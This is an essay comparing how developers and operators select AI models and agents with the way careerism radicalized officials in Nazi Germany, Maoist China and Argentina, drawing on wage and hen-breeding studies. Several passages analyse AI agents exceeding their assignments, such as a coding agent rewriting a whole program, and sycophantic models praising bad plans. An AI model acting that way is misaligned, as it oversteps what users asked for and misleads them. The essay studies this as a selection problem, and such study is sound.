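# Selection among AI models and agents compared with careerism among officials

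## How ambitious officials drove policy to extremes, and what the comparison with AI claims

The German historian Hans Mommsen introduced the term "cumulative radicalization" in 1976, in an encyclopaedia article on National Socialism, to describe policy that grows more extreme step by step without a plan fixed in advance. Ambition is part of the explanation. Officials under Hitler often lacked precise orders, so they guessed what he wanted and went beyond what anyone had asked. The regime tended to back those who guessed boldly.

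Companies that build or use AI also choose among candidates. A developer trains several versions of a model and releases one. A business that runs AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools) keeps those that perform well and drops the rest. Developers also repeatedly train models on the answers that people liked best. If the people choosing tend to like systems that do more than they were asked, the systems that survive may overreach, and may do so more with each round. The comparison is about this selection process and implies no moral likeness between a chatbot and the officials who organized mass murder. It also depends on the details of both cases, and historians disagree about how much careerism explains the German one.

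### Working towards the Führer

Mommsen's account rests on his view of Hitler as a "weak dictator", a phrase he used in a footnote to his book on the Nazi civil service. Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial and research institute in Jerusalem, explains the phrase in an essay published after Mommsen's death in 2015. Mommsen accepted that Hitler's will settled any argument in which someone could invoke it, but he argued that Hitler avoided decisions of principle, took only a sporadic interest in administration and left his lieutenants to fight one another. Many of the initiatives that made policy harsher therefore came from below.

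The British historian Ian Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, gave this conduct its best-known name. He took it from a routine speech of 21 February 1934 by Werner Willikens, state secretary in the Ministry of Food. According to Neal Ascherson in *Hopping in His Matchbox*, a review of Volker Ullrich's biography of Hitler, Willikens was addressing agriculture officials from all over Germany. He told them that the Führer could hardly dictate everything he meant to achieve sooner or later, and that too many people had simply waited for instructions. Everyone, he said, had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". An official who got it wrong would notice soon enough, but one who got it right would some day receive "the sudden legal confirmation of his work". Willikens was promising that officials could act without authority and have their actions legalized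 afterwards.

The process began with aims too vague to carry out. Hitler spoke of national rebirth and racial purity, and he seldom wrote anything down. Kershaw counts only one major policy document that Hitler wrote himself between 1933 and 1945, a 1936 memorandum on the economy, and Hitler at first gave copies to only two people. In October 1938 Lammers, the head of the Reich Chancellery, wrote to beg for a meeting about urgent business that had piled up since early September. Officials who wanted direction relied on speeches, hints and second-hand remarks.

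Several offices then interpreted the same hints at once. State ministries and party offices had overlapping duties, and Hitler kept adding special plenipotentiaries who answered only to him. The cabinet, where ministers might have settled their differences, stopped meeting in early 1938. Mommsen (2012) observes in *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship* that new agencies of this kind made the regime more efficient in the short run, but they pursued their own agendas and the unity of the government dissolved.

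Rivals in this position had a reason to exceed their orders. An extreme example comes from the parts of Poland that Germany annexed in 1939. Hitler said he asked only that his governors there be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Kershaw describes Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the Warthegau competing in brutality to report success first. In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. When others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and wanted to consult Hitler, Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask again, because Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement with regard to the Jews.

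According to Kershaw, an initiative that fitted Hitler's broad aims was more or less sure of approval from above, unless it was inopportune or counter-productive. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, instigated the pogrom of November 1938, and Hitler expressly approved it. Ascherson writes that Hitler often watched a policy emerge from an underling and then adopted it as his own "irrevocable decision".

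Each measure Hitler approved became the starting point for the next proposal. Weeks before he took power, the German Doctors' Association proposed a sterilization law that still required consent. The law of July 1933 removed the requirement for consent. By 1939 the regime could contemplate killing patients, and a few lines on Hitler's private notepaper were enough to authorize a programme that killed more than 70,000 mentally ill and disabled people by mid-1941. Kershaw's later essay, *The concept of “cumulative radicalisation”* (1995), describes forces inside the regime that constantly pushed each other into more radical measures and became increasingly difficult to deflect.

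### Why historians speak of Darwinism

Kershaw attributes an "instinctive Darwinism" to Hitler, who would not take sides in a dispute until a winner had emerged. Ascherson also applies the word Darwinism to the struggle among Nazi institutions, each of which was trying to make up Hitler's mind for him. The word partly fits. Natural selection can work without a designer when variants differ, some survive in their environment, and offspring resemble the survivors. Subordinates supplied the variants, which were competing proposals and offices. Hitler backed the winners, and later proposals built on them.

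Kershaw finds no systematic policy of divide and rule, in which Hitler would have set his officials against one another for his own safety. Hitler disliked administrative work, and protecting his image of infallibility made it hard for him to intervene in a quarrel whose outcome was still open. Mommsen's 1983–84 essay *Adolf Hitler in der Sicht von Gefolgsleuten und Zeitgenossen* likewise traces the disorder mainly to Hitler's habit of treating politics as propaganda, which ruled out the compromises that stabilize a government. The race between Forster and Greiser was allegedly the opposite of what Hitler wanted. A selector (whoever or whatever decides which candidate to keep) can evidently cause a contest unintentionally by setting a loose target and welcoming whoever reports success.

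The analogy fits policies better than people. Hitler was very reluctant to discard old comrades, even the widely disliked Julius Streicher, whose loyalty in the movement's early years protected him. Ambitious men did rise. Adolf Eichmann went from a menial role to managing the "Final Solution", a career Kershaw calls a classic example. But at the top, the regime seems to have selected among proposals more ruthlessly than among officials. A similar distinction applies to AI, where a developer may choose among whole models or among single answers from one model.

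### How much careers explain

In 1981, the British historian Tim Mason divided scholars of the Third Reich into intentionalists and functionalists, and historians kept using the labels. Intentionalists emphasize Hitler's purposes. Eberhard Jäckel argued that Hitler had consistently pursued two main goals since the mid-1920s, living space in the East and the liquidation of European Jewry. Karl Dietrich Bracher held that National Socialism's fate depended on Hitler. Functionalists emphasize how the regime worked. Mommsen, a functionalist, granted that Hitler kept an unchallenged veto to the end, but denied that his ideology and mostly ad hoc interventions could explain how persecution turned into extermination.

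Command from above and improvisation below were both part of the process that led to the Holocaust, and each side of the debate has evidence that the other must explain. Mommsen argued that the scheme for deporting Jews to Madagascar showed that no extermination plan was being considered until 1941, and he maintained that Hitler never gave a formal order for the "Final Solution". But officials can work towards a goal only if somebody has set one, and Hitler had proclaimed his hatred of Jews for two decades. Some decisive steps also came from the top. The Yad Vashem essay recounts that on 17 September 1941 Hitler and Himmler decided to start deporting the Jews of Germany to the East. This put pressure on Greiser's territory and contributed to the decision to set up the Chełmno extermination camp there.

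Critics also raised a moral objection. Mommsen (2009), himself a functionalist, reports in *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship* that they accused functionalists of indirectly clearing the perpetrators of blame by stressing the system. By then he expected his own interpretation to give way to one that puts more weight on Hitler's charisma and the ideal of a "people's community". Kershaw stands somewhere between the camps. In his account, Hitler repeatedly set the barbaric tone, and willing helpers did most of the rest.

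Even functionalists see careerism (acting to win advancement, whatever one believes about the policy) as one driver among several. Mommsen told an Israeli audience that many of those who carried out the murders acted from blind obedience, a misguided idea of efficiency, career motives or a simple wish to get along. Kershaw's list of people who worked towards the Führer includes doctors who believed in eugenics, businessmen out to ruin a competitor, and conservatives who disliked the Nazis but feared the Bolsheviks more. Fear of the regime was another driver, though Mommsen thought it one-sided to explain events by terror alone.

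Stalin's officials had more to fear from their leader than Hitler's did, and presumably as much to gain by pleasing him. Yet Kershaw, comparing the two regimes, finds no inexorable radicalization in the Soviet Union, where policy even became less radical in some respects by the mid-1930s. Ambition seems to drive policy to extremes only when the goal has no natural stopping point and nobody is left who can restrain it. Much of Kershaw's evidence comes from speeches, letters and single careers, which can show that zeal was sometimes rewarded but not how often. Measuring that requires personnel records of the kind that economists have analysed for China and Argentina.

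### Incentive and selection, zeal and ingratiation

Zeal here means going beyond what was asked, in the direction the superior presumably wants. It can become common in an office in two ways.

Suppose an office has a hundred junior officials. Twenty of them go further than their instructions by temperament, and the other eighty do as they are told. The minister fills ten vacant posts as head of section, all from the twenty. Every new head of section is a zealot, compared with one in five of the original juniors, though nobody has changed their behaviour. This is a selection effect, in which the make-up of a group changes because someone keeps or promotes some members and passes over others. Now suppose the eighty notice who got the posts and begin to exceed their own instructions in the hope of the next vacancy. This is an incentive effect, in which individuals change because they expect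 a reward.

An office where officials act zealously to win promotion can look the same from outside as one filled with officials who are zealous by temperament. One way to tell them apart is to follow the same individuals over time. Another is to stop rewarding zeal. Officials who wanted promotion will then tend to stop, while those who are zealous by temperament will carry on until someone replaces them. Willikens was appealing to incentives when he promised his listeners a reward. Eichmann's rise is compatible with either incentives or selection, and the two can operate together.

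Zeal also differs from ingratiation, which means winning approval by flattery or agreement. Hitler used to entertain his guests with comic imitations of party colleagues, and Ascherson notes that the guests laughed heartily. Their laughter pleased him but changed no policy, whereas Greiser's zealous recommendation of May 1942 would have killed 35,000 people. Unlike a flatterer, a zealous subordinate also risks annoying his superior by acting when he should have asked.

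AI researchers call ingratiation in a model sycophancy, as when a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan. A coding agent that rewrites half the program when asked to repair one function is zealous. Users may reward either behavior with a positive rating, but a finding about sycophancy does not necessarily apply to zeal.

### How developers make a language model and choose one to release

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is first trained on an enormous body of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the one that actually follows more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

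Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers. They then collect feedback by having the model produce two or more answers to the same request and having a person or another model choose the best one. Developers can use many such judgements to train a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, the developer samples several answers, keeps the preferred one and trains the model to imitate it.

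Neither procedure requires the model to want anything. The "reward" is a number in a formula for changing the model's parameters, and answers that earned a high number become more common. In that respect, fine-tuning is more like selecting among outputs than offering a promotion. A capable model might still notice signs that someone is grading its answers and change its behavior in response, which would be closer to an incentive effect. Distinguishing selection from an incentive effect requires evidence about the particular model.

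Developers usually end up with several versions of a model, trained on different data, with different feedback, or stopped at different points. They compare these by running benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically), asking staff and outside testers for their judgement, and often running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares how they respond. Someone then decides which version to release to the public, if any. The public's reactions can provide feedback for fine-tuning the next version.

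### Three points of selection and a fourth question

Releasing a model is the closest equivalent to promoting an official. The developer chooses among whole models, and users' reactions may weigh heavily in the decision. If users in an A/B test prefer an overeager version and the developer relies on the test alone, everyone gets that version. But the developer can also overrule the test or release nothing, and Kershaw's emphasis on the absence of checks suggests that this power to refuse matters a good deal.

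Operators, the businesses and individuals who use agents, select among them by deciding which to keep. They may compare agents built on different models, or agents that share a model and differ only in their instructions and tools. Often the selection is automatic, based on a score that counts finished tasks but doesn't measure how the agent finished them. An agent that ignores the limits of its assignment may well score higher by finishing more tasks.

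Fine-tuning on preferred outputs selects among single answers, and a preferred answer becomes part of what the next version of the model tends to do. This is more like Hitler adopting a subordinate's proposal than promoting an official, because the proposal becomes policy whatever happens to the person who made it.

The fourth question is whether selection can produce escalation, a continuing rise from one version to the next, when no model seeks advancement. Willikens's listeners understood what he was offering them, but a model need not understand such an offer. In the example of the minister's office, the senior ranks became zealous though no official was responding to a reward. Zeal in that example has a limit, however, because a minister who keeps promoting from the same hundred juniors will never find a head of section more zealous than the most zealous of them. Escalation can continue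 past that limit only if a lineage (a series of versions in which each is built from an earlier one or trained on its outputs) passes on the difference for which the selector chose it, and new variants keep appearing that go further. In Germany, the shifting baseline let escalation continue, because each approved measure made a harsher one thinkable. Repeated fine-tuning could do the same among models, until the people choosing them begin to find more zeal unwelcome.

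## Officials whose careers were measured: China's Great Leap Forward and Argentina's secret police

Researchers can measure careerism by comparing officials who have much to gain from a promotion with officials who have little. If both groups receive the same orders and the first group goes further, ambition is a plausible reason. Political scientists have made this comparison for China's provincial leaders in the late 1950s and for Argentine army officers in the 1970s. In both cases, however, officials with more to gain may also differ in their beliefs and temperaments. An American company that fits car windscreens kept records good enough to separate the two explanations, and its method is useful for thinking about AI.

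### Grain and rank in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and industrial output at extraordinary speed. Provincial leaders had to deliver grain to the state, and many took so much that the villages had too little left to eat. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Some provinces suffered far more than others, and Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked whether the careers of the men in charge could explain the difference. (The nomenklatura was the class of officials whom the Communist Party appointed to important posts.)

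The study measured radicalism by excessive grain procurement, roughly how much grain the authorities took beyond a normal level. This fits the definition of zeal quite well, because Mao wanted grain and an official who wanted to impress him could always take a little more from the villages.

The comparison depends on the structure of the party's Central Committee. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) outlines the three highest levels: alternate members of the committee, full members, and the Politburo, which had only about 20 people. Most of Mao's Politburo had founded the party, gone on the Long March or fought as guerrillas before 1949, and it was very difficult to get in without that history. A provincial leader who was already a full member therefore had little chance of rising further. An alternate member could still realistically hope for promotion to full member, which brought greater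 privileges, status and power.

Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher than provinces under full members. They linked this to roughly 1.11 more deaths per thousand people each year, which would be about 33,000 deaths a year in a province of 30 million. They estimated that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate, so most of the famine would have had other causes.

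Kung and Chen reported that alternate members were more radical than full members, which suggests that alternates were responding to a reward they still hoped for. If the party had filled the higher rank by picking the most zealous alternates, full members should have been the more radical group. But alternates may have been younger, or more devoted to Mao, and might have taken more grain even with no prospect of promotion.

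### What is left of the Chinese finding

In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, issued an Expression of Concern warning that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The article may have inaccurately described the statistical models behind some of its estimates, and Kung and Chen may have compiled or calculated some of their indicators incorrectly. The journal didn't require authors to deposit their data in 2011, and Kung and Chen have told the editors that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the original analysis.

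The editors refer readers to two 2014 articles for a fuller examination of the errors. One of them, *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?* by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, names both political loyalty and career incentives in its subtitle. A loyal official and an ambitious one may deliver the same amount of grain, and we can't tell them apart by rank alone.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again using regression discontinuity. Central Committee members were ranked, and a cutoff in the ranking separated full members from alternates. People just above and just below the cutoff were probably much alike in experience and standing, but only those below it still had the promotion to full membership ahead of them. Comparing these people should therefore remove many of the other differences that confuse the wider comparison. Kung found that the gap in grain procurement near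 the cutoff was three times the average gap between all alternates and all full members.

This retest gives some support to the claims that alternates took more grain than full members and that ambition was the reason. It tests the incentive explanation better than the original test did. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so the number of leaders near the line must have been small, and one of the two original authors did the retesting. The 3%, the 1.11 deaths per thousand and the 16.83% shouldn't be used as evidence about careerism, because the data are gone and the journal's own editors are doubtful.

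Shortly before the Leap, according to Kung's article, Mao made exceptional promotions of some low-ranking full members who were radical, a case that resembles the minister's office in the previous section. Kung suggests that Mao wanted a demonstration effect that would spur on other full members who had little motivation left. If so, Mao was using selection to create an incentive. The promotions put a few more radicals in high positions, and everyone else could see that radical conduct could still earn a promotion that had seemed out of reach.

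Ambition was not the only pressure on these officials. The Anti-Rightist Campaign of the late 1950s had persecuted many local officials just before the Leap, so those who remained had good reason to look eager whether or not they wanted promotion.

### Who joined Battalion 601

The Argentine evidence is much firmer because it covers an entire officer corps person by person. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2020) examined why historians so often describe secret policemen as mediocre. They studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the army unit at the centre of repression in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. Its agents spied on citizens and kidnapped people suspected of subversion, most of whom were tortured in secret detention centres and eventually killed.

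The Argentine army had an "up-or-out" system, in which officers repeatedly passed over for promotion had to retire. Cadets near the top of their class at the military academy were far more likely to become generals, while most of those near the bottom left the army as mid-level officers. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that an ambitious officer with poor grades needed some other way to stand out. Secret police work offered one because officers with better prospects avoided it as unpleasant and morally repugnant. A Uruguayan officer they quote recalled that repressive zeal was "rewarded by the authorities either in promotion or in assignment".

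To test this, they collected the records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the academy between 1947 and 1975 and identified the 152 who served in the battalion. They then turned each officer's class position into a score from 0 to 100:

graduation rank = (position in class − 1) ÷ (class size − 1) × 100

The best graduate of any year scores 0 and the worst scores 100, which makes large and small classes comparable. Someone who came 26th in a class of 101 scores 25.

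For an otherwise average infantry officer, the predicted chance of serving in the battalion was 2.5% if he graduated at the top of his class and 9% if he graduated at the bottom. Scharpf and Gläßel call this a 360% increase, but 9% is 3.6 times 2.5%, which is an increase of 260%. The difference remained after they accounted for the officer's branch, his age on entering the academy, the literacy rate of his home province and how much of his training had taken place under earlier military governments. Even so, the same estimate implies that 91 of every 100 infantry officers at the bottom of their class never joined.

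Joining the battalion seems to have helped officers' careers. Scharpf and Gläßel matched members with officers from the same class who had similar grades, and found that members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average and retired at higher ranks. The true benefit may have been greater, since several of those implicated in repression faced discharge after the dictatorship fell in 1983. But matching on grades doesn't account for ambition. If the weak graduates who joined were the most driven ones, some of them might have stayed in the army longer anyway.

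Incentive and selection are hard to separate here. Every year officers could state where they wanted to serve, and the general staff decided. A weak graduate who asked for the battalion in the hope of a better career was responding to an incentive. Such men asked more often and the army accepted them, so weak graduates became more common in the battalion than in the rest of the army, which is a selection effect. The army also selected officers for how much they needed the job. Scharpf and Gläßel think this suited the regime, since an officer with few other prospects was less likely to refuse an order.

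The evidence about the selectors' own choices is weaker. New members could not choose their department, and commanders more often placed those with poor grades in Central Reunión, the department that carried out kidnappings and killings. Inside the battalion, academy grades no longer predicted who won promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that superiors who had been weak students preferred subordinates who posed no threat. That's possible, but with only 152 officers, the study could easily have missed a real effect of grades on promotion.

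The records also don't measure how officers behaved once they had joined, so they can't show whether the worst graduates were more brutal than their colleagues or exceeded their instructions more often. The study shows who was willing to enter a violent organization and what they gained from it. The claim that career pressure made them zealous rests on theory and on testimony from several countries.

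Scharpf and Gläßel have since extended the argument in a book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*. In an essay about it, *The secret police playbook*, they describe adding case studies from Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia to the Argentine records. They dispute the common assumption that true believers fill such organizations. Eichmann's rise from a menial role fits their view fairly well, though a person can both believe in a policy and want a career from it.

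### Splitting a change in two

A company's average output can rise because its workers speed up or because faster workers replace slower ones. Measuring the two effects separately requires comparing each worker's output with that worker's own earlier output.

The economist Edward Lazear did this with data from Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. During 1994 and 1995 the company gradually switched its fitters from hourly pay to a piece rate of about $20 per installation, with a guarantee of roughly $11 an hour if their earnings fell short. The change took 18 months, so most fitters worked under both schemes. Lazear's working paper *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) uses monthly output figures for 3,707 fitters over 19 months.

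Average output rose from 2.69 windscreens a day under hourly pay to 3.23 under piece rates. Lazear adjusted for the month and year, because broken windscreens are more common in some seasons, and estimated a gain of 36%. When he also gave each worker a separate baseline, so that the estimate reflected only changes within the same person, the gain fell to 20%. He concluded that about five-ninths of the improvement was an incentive effect.

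These percentages are approximate because Lazear worked with the logarithm of output. In logarithms, the two parts can be added, so 0.20 from the same workers plus 0.16 from everything else gives 0.36. In ordinary percentages, 0.36 is an increase of about 43%, and 0.20 is about 22%. That conversion probably explains most of the difference between the working paper and the version Lazear published in 2000, which gives the total as 44%.

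Teaching slides from MIT's Sloan business school, *Safelight Autoglass*, present the result as a 40% gain, with 20% from the same workers and 20% from attracting better ones. That split is a little too simple, because Lazear pointed out that the order in which Safelite moved people to the new scheme could also affect the overall figure. If good workers had switched first, piece rates would look better than they were. The 0.16 may therefore reflect more than a change in who worked there.

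There is separate evidence that the workforce changed. The new scheme raised turnover by about 0.7 percentage points a month and made fast fitters less likely to leave relative to slow ones. Fitters hired after the switch installed slightly fewer windscreens than those hired before it (3.00 a day against 3.17), but they had had less time to learn. Lazear estimated that with equal experience they would have been faster. Shaw and Lazear later studied a car-glass company and found that output was 53% higher after a year in the job than at the start, and that workers who stayed longer had learned faster early on.

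The figures on sick leave are the most striking for a comparison with AI. Average paid sick time fell by almost 60% after the switch, but Lazear found virtually no change when he compared each worker's sick time before and after. People who often took sick leave had left, and people who seldom took it had replaced them. Only a small part of the workforce was entitled to sick pay, so the sums were minor for Safelite. But a manager who looked only at the totals could easily have credited the drop to the new incentive, which made a sick day cost fitters more.

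Piece rates could also have encouraged careless work. Safelite guarded against this by making a fitter who botched a job replace the windscreen unpaid and pay for the new glass. It could enforce this rule because bad installations were usually discovered quickly and it knew who had done them. Without the rule, the scheme would have rewarded and retained people who were fast partly because they cut corners.

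### What carries over to a model without a career

A language model doesn't have a wage, a pension or a next rank. Suppose a developer with ten finished models used to release the one that made the fewest mistakes, but now releases the one that users like best. The public may get a much more zealous model than before. None of the ten has changed, so comparing each model with itself would show no incentive effect. The whole difference comes from the developer's choice, much as the fall in sick leave at Safelite came almost entirely from turnover.

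Without evidence that a particular model responds to a reward it expects, only the selection part of these human cases can carry over. That rules out much of the political evidence. The findings from Kung's work on China that have held up are mainly about incentives, so they have little bearing on a model that has no prospect of promotion. The exception is Mao's advancement of a few radicals, but if Kung is right, even that was meant to motivate the others. In Argentina, the process began with officers who asked to join because they wanted to rescue their careers, whereas models don't apply for posts. The general staff's decision to accept weak graduates and the commanders' habit of placing them where the violence was could carry over, but Scharpf and Gläßel could document this part least. Safelite gives the best evidence that selection alone can change how an organization behaves, although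 it concerns sick leave and windscreens rather than zeal.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to separate incentive effects from selection. If a company offers a chatbot under the same name for a year and retrains it every month on the answers users preferred, an observer who treated the chatbot as one worker would follow Lazear's method and record the change in that worker as an incentive effect. But the training may have kept some answers and dropped others without the model changing its behavior in anticipation of a reward. Whether the change counts as incentive or selection depends on whether one tracks the product, each version or each answer.

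A lineage of models also differs from a workforce in that a retrained chatbot starts each month from the version that the previous month's preferences produced. Safelite could keep its fastest fitters, but it had to recruit new ones from the same labour market as before, and their speed did not depend on who had stayed.

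## Selection without ambition: laying hens and research methods

Unlike Safelite, a breeder can start the next round with the daughters of the best hens. Hens aren't trying to get ahead, so when a flock's inherited behaviour changes over generations, either the breeder's choices or chance caused it. Breeders predict such changes with simple equations, and the same equations apply when a developer keeps one language model out of ten.

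### The arithmetic of keeping the best

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that splits any change in a group's average into two parts. Let z be the zeal of each candidate, and let w be the number of places it fills in the next round, whether by surviving or by being copied. Then

change in average zeal = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here w̄ is the average of w, and E means the average over all candidates. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when more zealous candidates tend to fill more places. Δz is the difference in zeal between a candidate and whatever later fills its places. Average zeal can change because some candidates get more places than others, or because the occupants of those places differ in zeal from the candidates they came from.

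The minister who filled ten posts from a hundred juniors provides an easy test of the equation. Each of the twenty zealots has a z of 1 and everyone else has a z of 0, so average zeal is 0.2. The zealots get half a post each on average and the others get none, so w̄ is 0.1. The average of w × z is also 0.1, and the covariance is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing this by w̄ gives a rise of 0.8, from 0.2 among the juniors to 1.0 among the heads of section. If two of the ten turned cautious once they had the job, the second part of the equation would be −0.2 and the total rise would be 0.6.

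The second part would also include any effect of incentives on the people promoted, and any change that retraining made to a model after a developer had chosen it. The equation is an accounting identity that holds for officials, hens and software alike, so it cannot be used to predict anything until someone supplies the numbers.

For a developer who keeps one model out of ten, the first part is simply the gap in zeal between that model and the average of the ten. Breeders call this gap the selection differential, S. The breeder's equation predicts how much of it lasts:

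R = h² × S

R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next, and h² is the heritability, the share of the selected difference that reappears in the next generation. If breeders choose hens that lay 20 eggs more than the flock's average, and their daughters lay 5 more than that average, the heritability is 0.25. The other 15 eggs came from luck, good feed and other things that the mothers could not pass on.

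Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, lets users try them and keeps the one with the highest approval. If approval follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a figure that follows from the mathematics of the bell curve alone. A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of the values on a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

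The example needs two more numbers, and both are assumptions. Let the correlation between approval and zeal be 0.3, so that a model one standard deviation above average in approval is, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in zeal. Let heritability be 0.8, which would be high for hens but is plausible when the developer builds the next ten versions directly on the one it kept. Then:

- the model that the developer keeps is 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 standard deviations more zealous than the average of its batch;
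- the next batch is on average 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.37 standard deviations more zealous than the last;
- after five rounds the rise is about 1.85 standard deviations, provided that each new batch varies as much as the first.

At that point the average candidate is more zealous than about 97% of the original candidates. Yet a correlation of 0.3 means that zeal accounts for only 9% of the variation in approval. A developer reading the ratings could easily conclude that users cared about accuracy and speed, and never notice that users were also favoring zealous candidates.

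Comparing more candidates strengthens the effect, but less than proportionally. The rise per version is 0.14 with two candidates and 0.60 with a hundred. Noise in the ratings weakens the effect by lowering the correlation, and it can also lead to the selection of a mediocre model.

If the correlation is −0.1 instead, because overreach annoys users slightly more often than it pleases them, zeal falls by about 0.12 standard deviations per version and by about 0.62 over five versions, even though the developer still keeps the best-approved of ten. Selection on approval can therefore produce restraint as readily as zeal, depending on what the people giving the approval like.

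### When a shift becomes an escalation

A developer who selects once raises zeal once, and repeated selection keeps raising it only if later batches still vary. Breeders often find that a trait stops responding after many generations because selection has used up the flock's useful genetic differences. If the spread among the ten models halved with each version, the successive rises would be 0.37, 0.18, 0.09 and so on, and their total could never exceed 0.74. New training data and methods can replenish the variation among models, so a lineage of models need not run out of it as a closed flock does.

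For zeal to increase from release to release, each version must also inherit from the one before. If the developer builds every batch from the same original model and the same data, ignoring which candidate won last time, every release will be about 0.46 standard deviations more zealous than the average of its batch. But the fifth release will be no more zealous than the first, however strongly users prefer zeal, because heritability is zero.

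The strength of selection also depends on what the developer compares candidates with. If a developer accepts any candidate whose approval score reaches a fixed threshold, set one standard deviation above the average of the first batch, about 16 in 100 candidates pass at first. If average approval later rises by two standard deviations, 84 in 100 pass, and the test hardly selects at all. But if the developer asks users whether a new version is better than the current one, selection continues because each release becomes the standard for the next, much as each measure that Hitler approved became the starting point for the next proposal.

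Finally, the selector must want more of the trait even when there is already a lot of it. Someone who asks a coding agent to repair one function may be pleased when it also repairs a related fault, but angry when it rewrites the program. The correlation between his approval and the agent's zeal is positive below the level he likes best, zero at that level and negative above it, so zeal would settle near there. It could keep rising only if his taste shifted as he got used to each version, or if he couldn't see the harm the extra zeal was doing.

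### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens caged together peck one another, sometimes to death, and may then eat the dead birds. Egg producers limit the damage by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. In 1982, William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, began an experiment to eliminate the problem through breeding.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment in which each cage held one sire family, the daughters of a single father. Muir kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. He therefore rejected outstanding layers in bad cages and bred from modest ones in good cages.

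Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Over the same period, the average number of days a hen survived during the year rose from 169 to 348, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Eggs per hen housed is the total number of eggs divided by the number of hens placed in the cages at the start, so every early death lowers it. The surviving hens also laid more often, on 68% of days instead of 52%, but on a logarithmic scale nearly three-quarters of the gain in eggs came from hens staying alive. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

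These figures come from one line of birds over time, so better feed or care could have contributed. Muir kept an unselected control line, but he housed those birds one to a cage, where mortality was 9.1%. This suggests that by the sixth generation, living with other hens was no more dangerous for the selected birds than living alone was for the controls. It can't show how unselected birds would have fared in shared cages in the same year.

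A later comparison corrected that. Craig and Muir (1996), in the behavioural part of *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, placed three stocks with intact beaks in both single-bird cages and cages of twelve: the group-selected line, its unselected control and a commercial strain. According to Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, the commercial birds came from the same original stock, but the company had continued selecting them for twenty years by their productivity in single-bird cages.

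When each bird lived alone, the commercial strain laid the most eggs, the group-selected line came second and the control came last. In cages of twelve, the group-selected line laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in those cages had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 20% of the group-selected ones. Selecting for individual output had apparently made the birds far more dangerous to one another, although the breeder wanted only eggs.

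The 20% is well above the 8.8% in Muir's original trial, so group selection had greatly reduced the killing but had not ended it. The comparison also had only one line of birds for each method of selection. Two separated flocks can become different by chance over twenty years, so the commercial strain's record is weaker evidence about individual selection than an experiment with several lines for each method would be.

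### What a hen's own record leaves out

*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) tells the popular version of the story, in which the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive and get their eggs at their neighbours' expense. Breeding from them would select directly for bullying. The commercial hens don't quite fit this account, because their breeder had tested them alone, where a hen can't gain by pecking others. Their aggression must have come with another trait the breeder was selecting for, or built up by chance because nothing in the test counted against it. Beak trimming and dim light on the farms would have helped to hide it.

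The popular version does describe a real problem for breeders, and Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the theory behind it. A hen's genes affect her own record, which is the direct effect, and also the records of the hens around her, which is the social effect. In a cage of n hens her total breeding value is

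total breeding value = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

A hen in a cage of twelve might lay 10 extra eggs a year because she drives the others from the feed, while each of her eleven neighbours lays 3 fewer as a result. Her net effect on the cage's output is 10 − 11 × 3 = −23 eggs. A breeder who counts eggs by the cage will see this loss, but one who records each hen's own eggs will breed from her.

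Ellen and colleagues write the response to selection as intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation. Intensity is how far above average the chosen animals are, like the 1.54 in the example of the ten models. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the total breeding value. When cage mates are unrelated and the genes that benefit a hen are harmful enough to her neighbours, accuracy is negative, and a breeder who selects for more eggs gets fewer.

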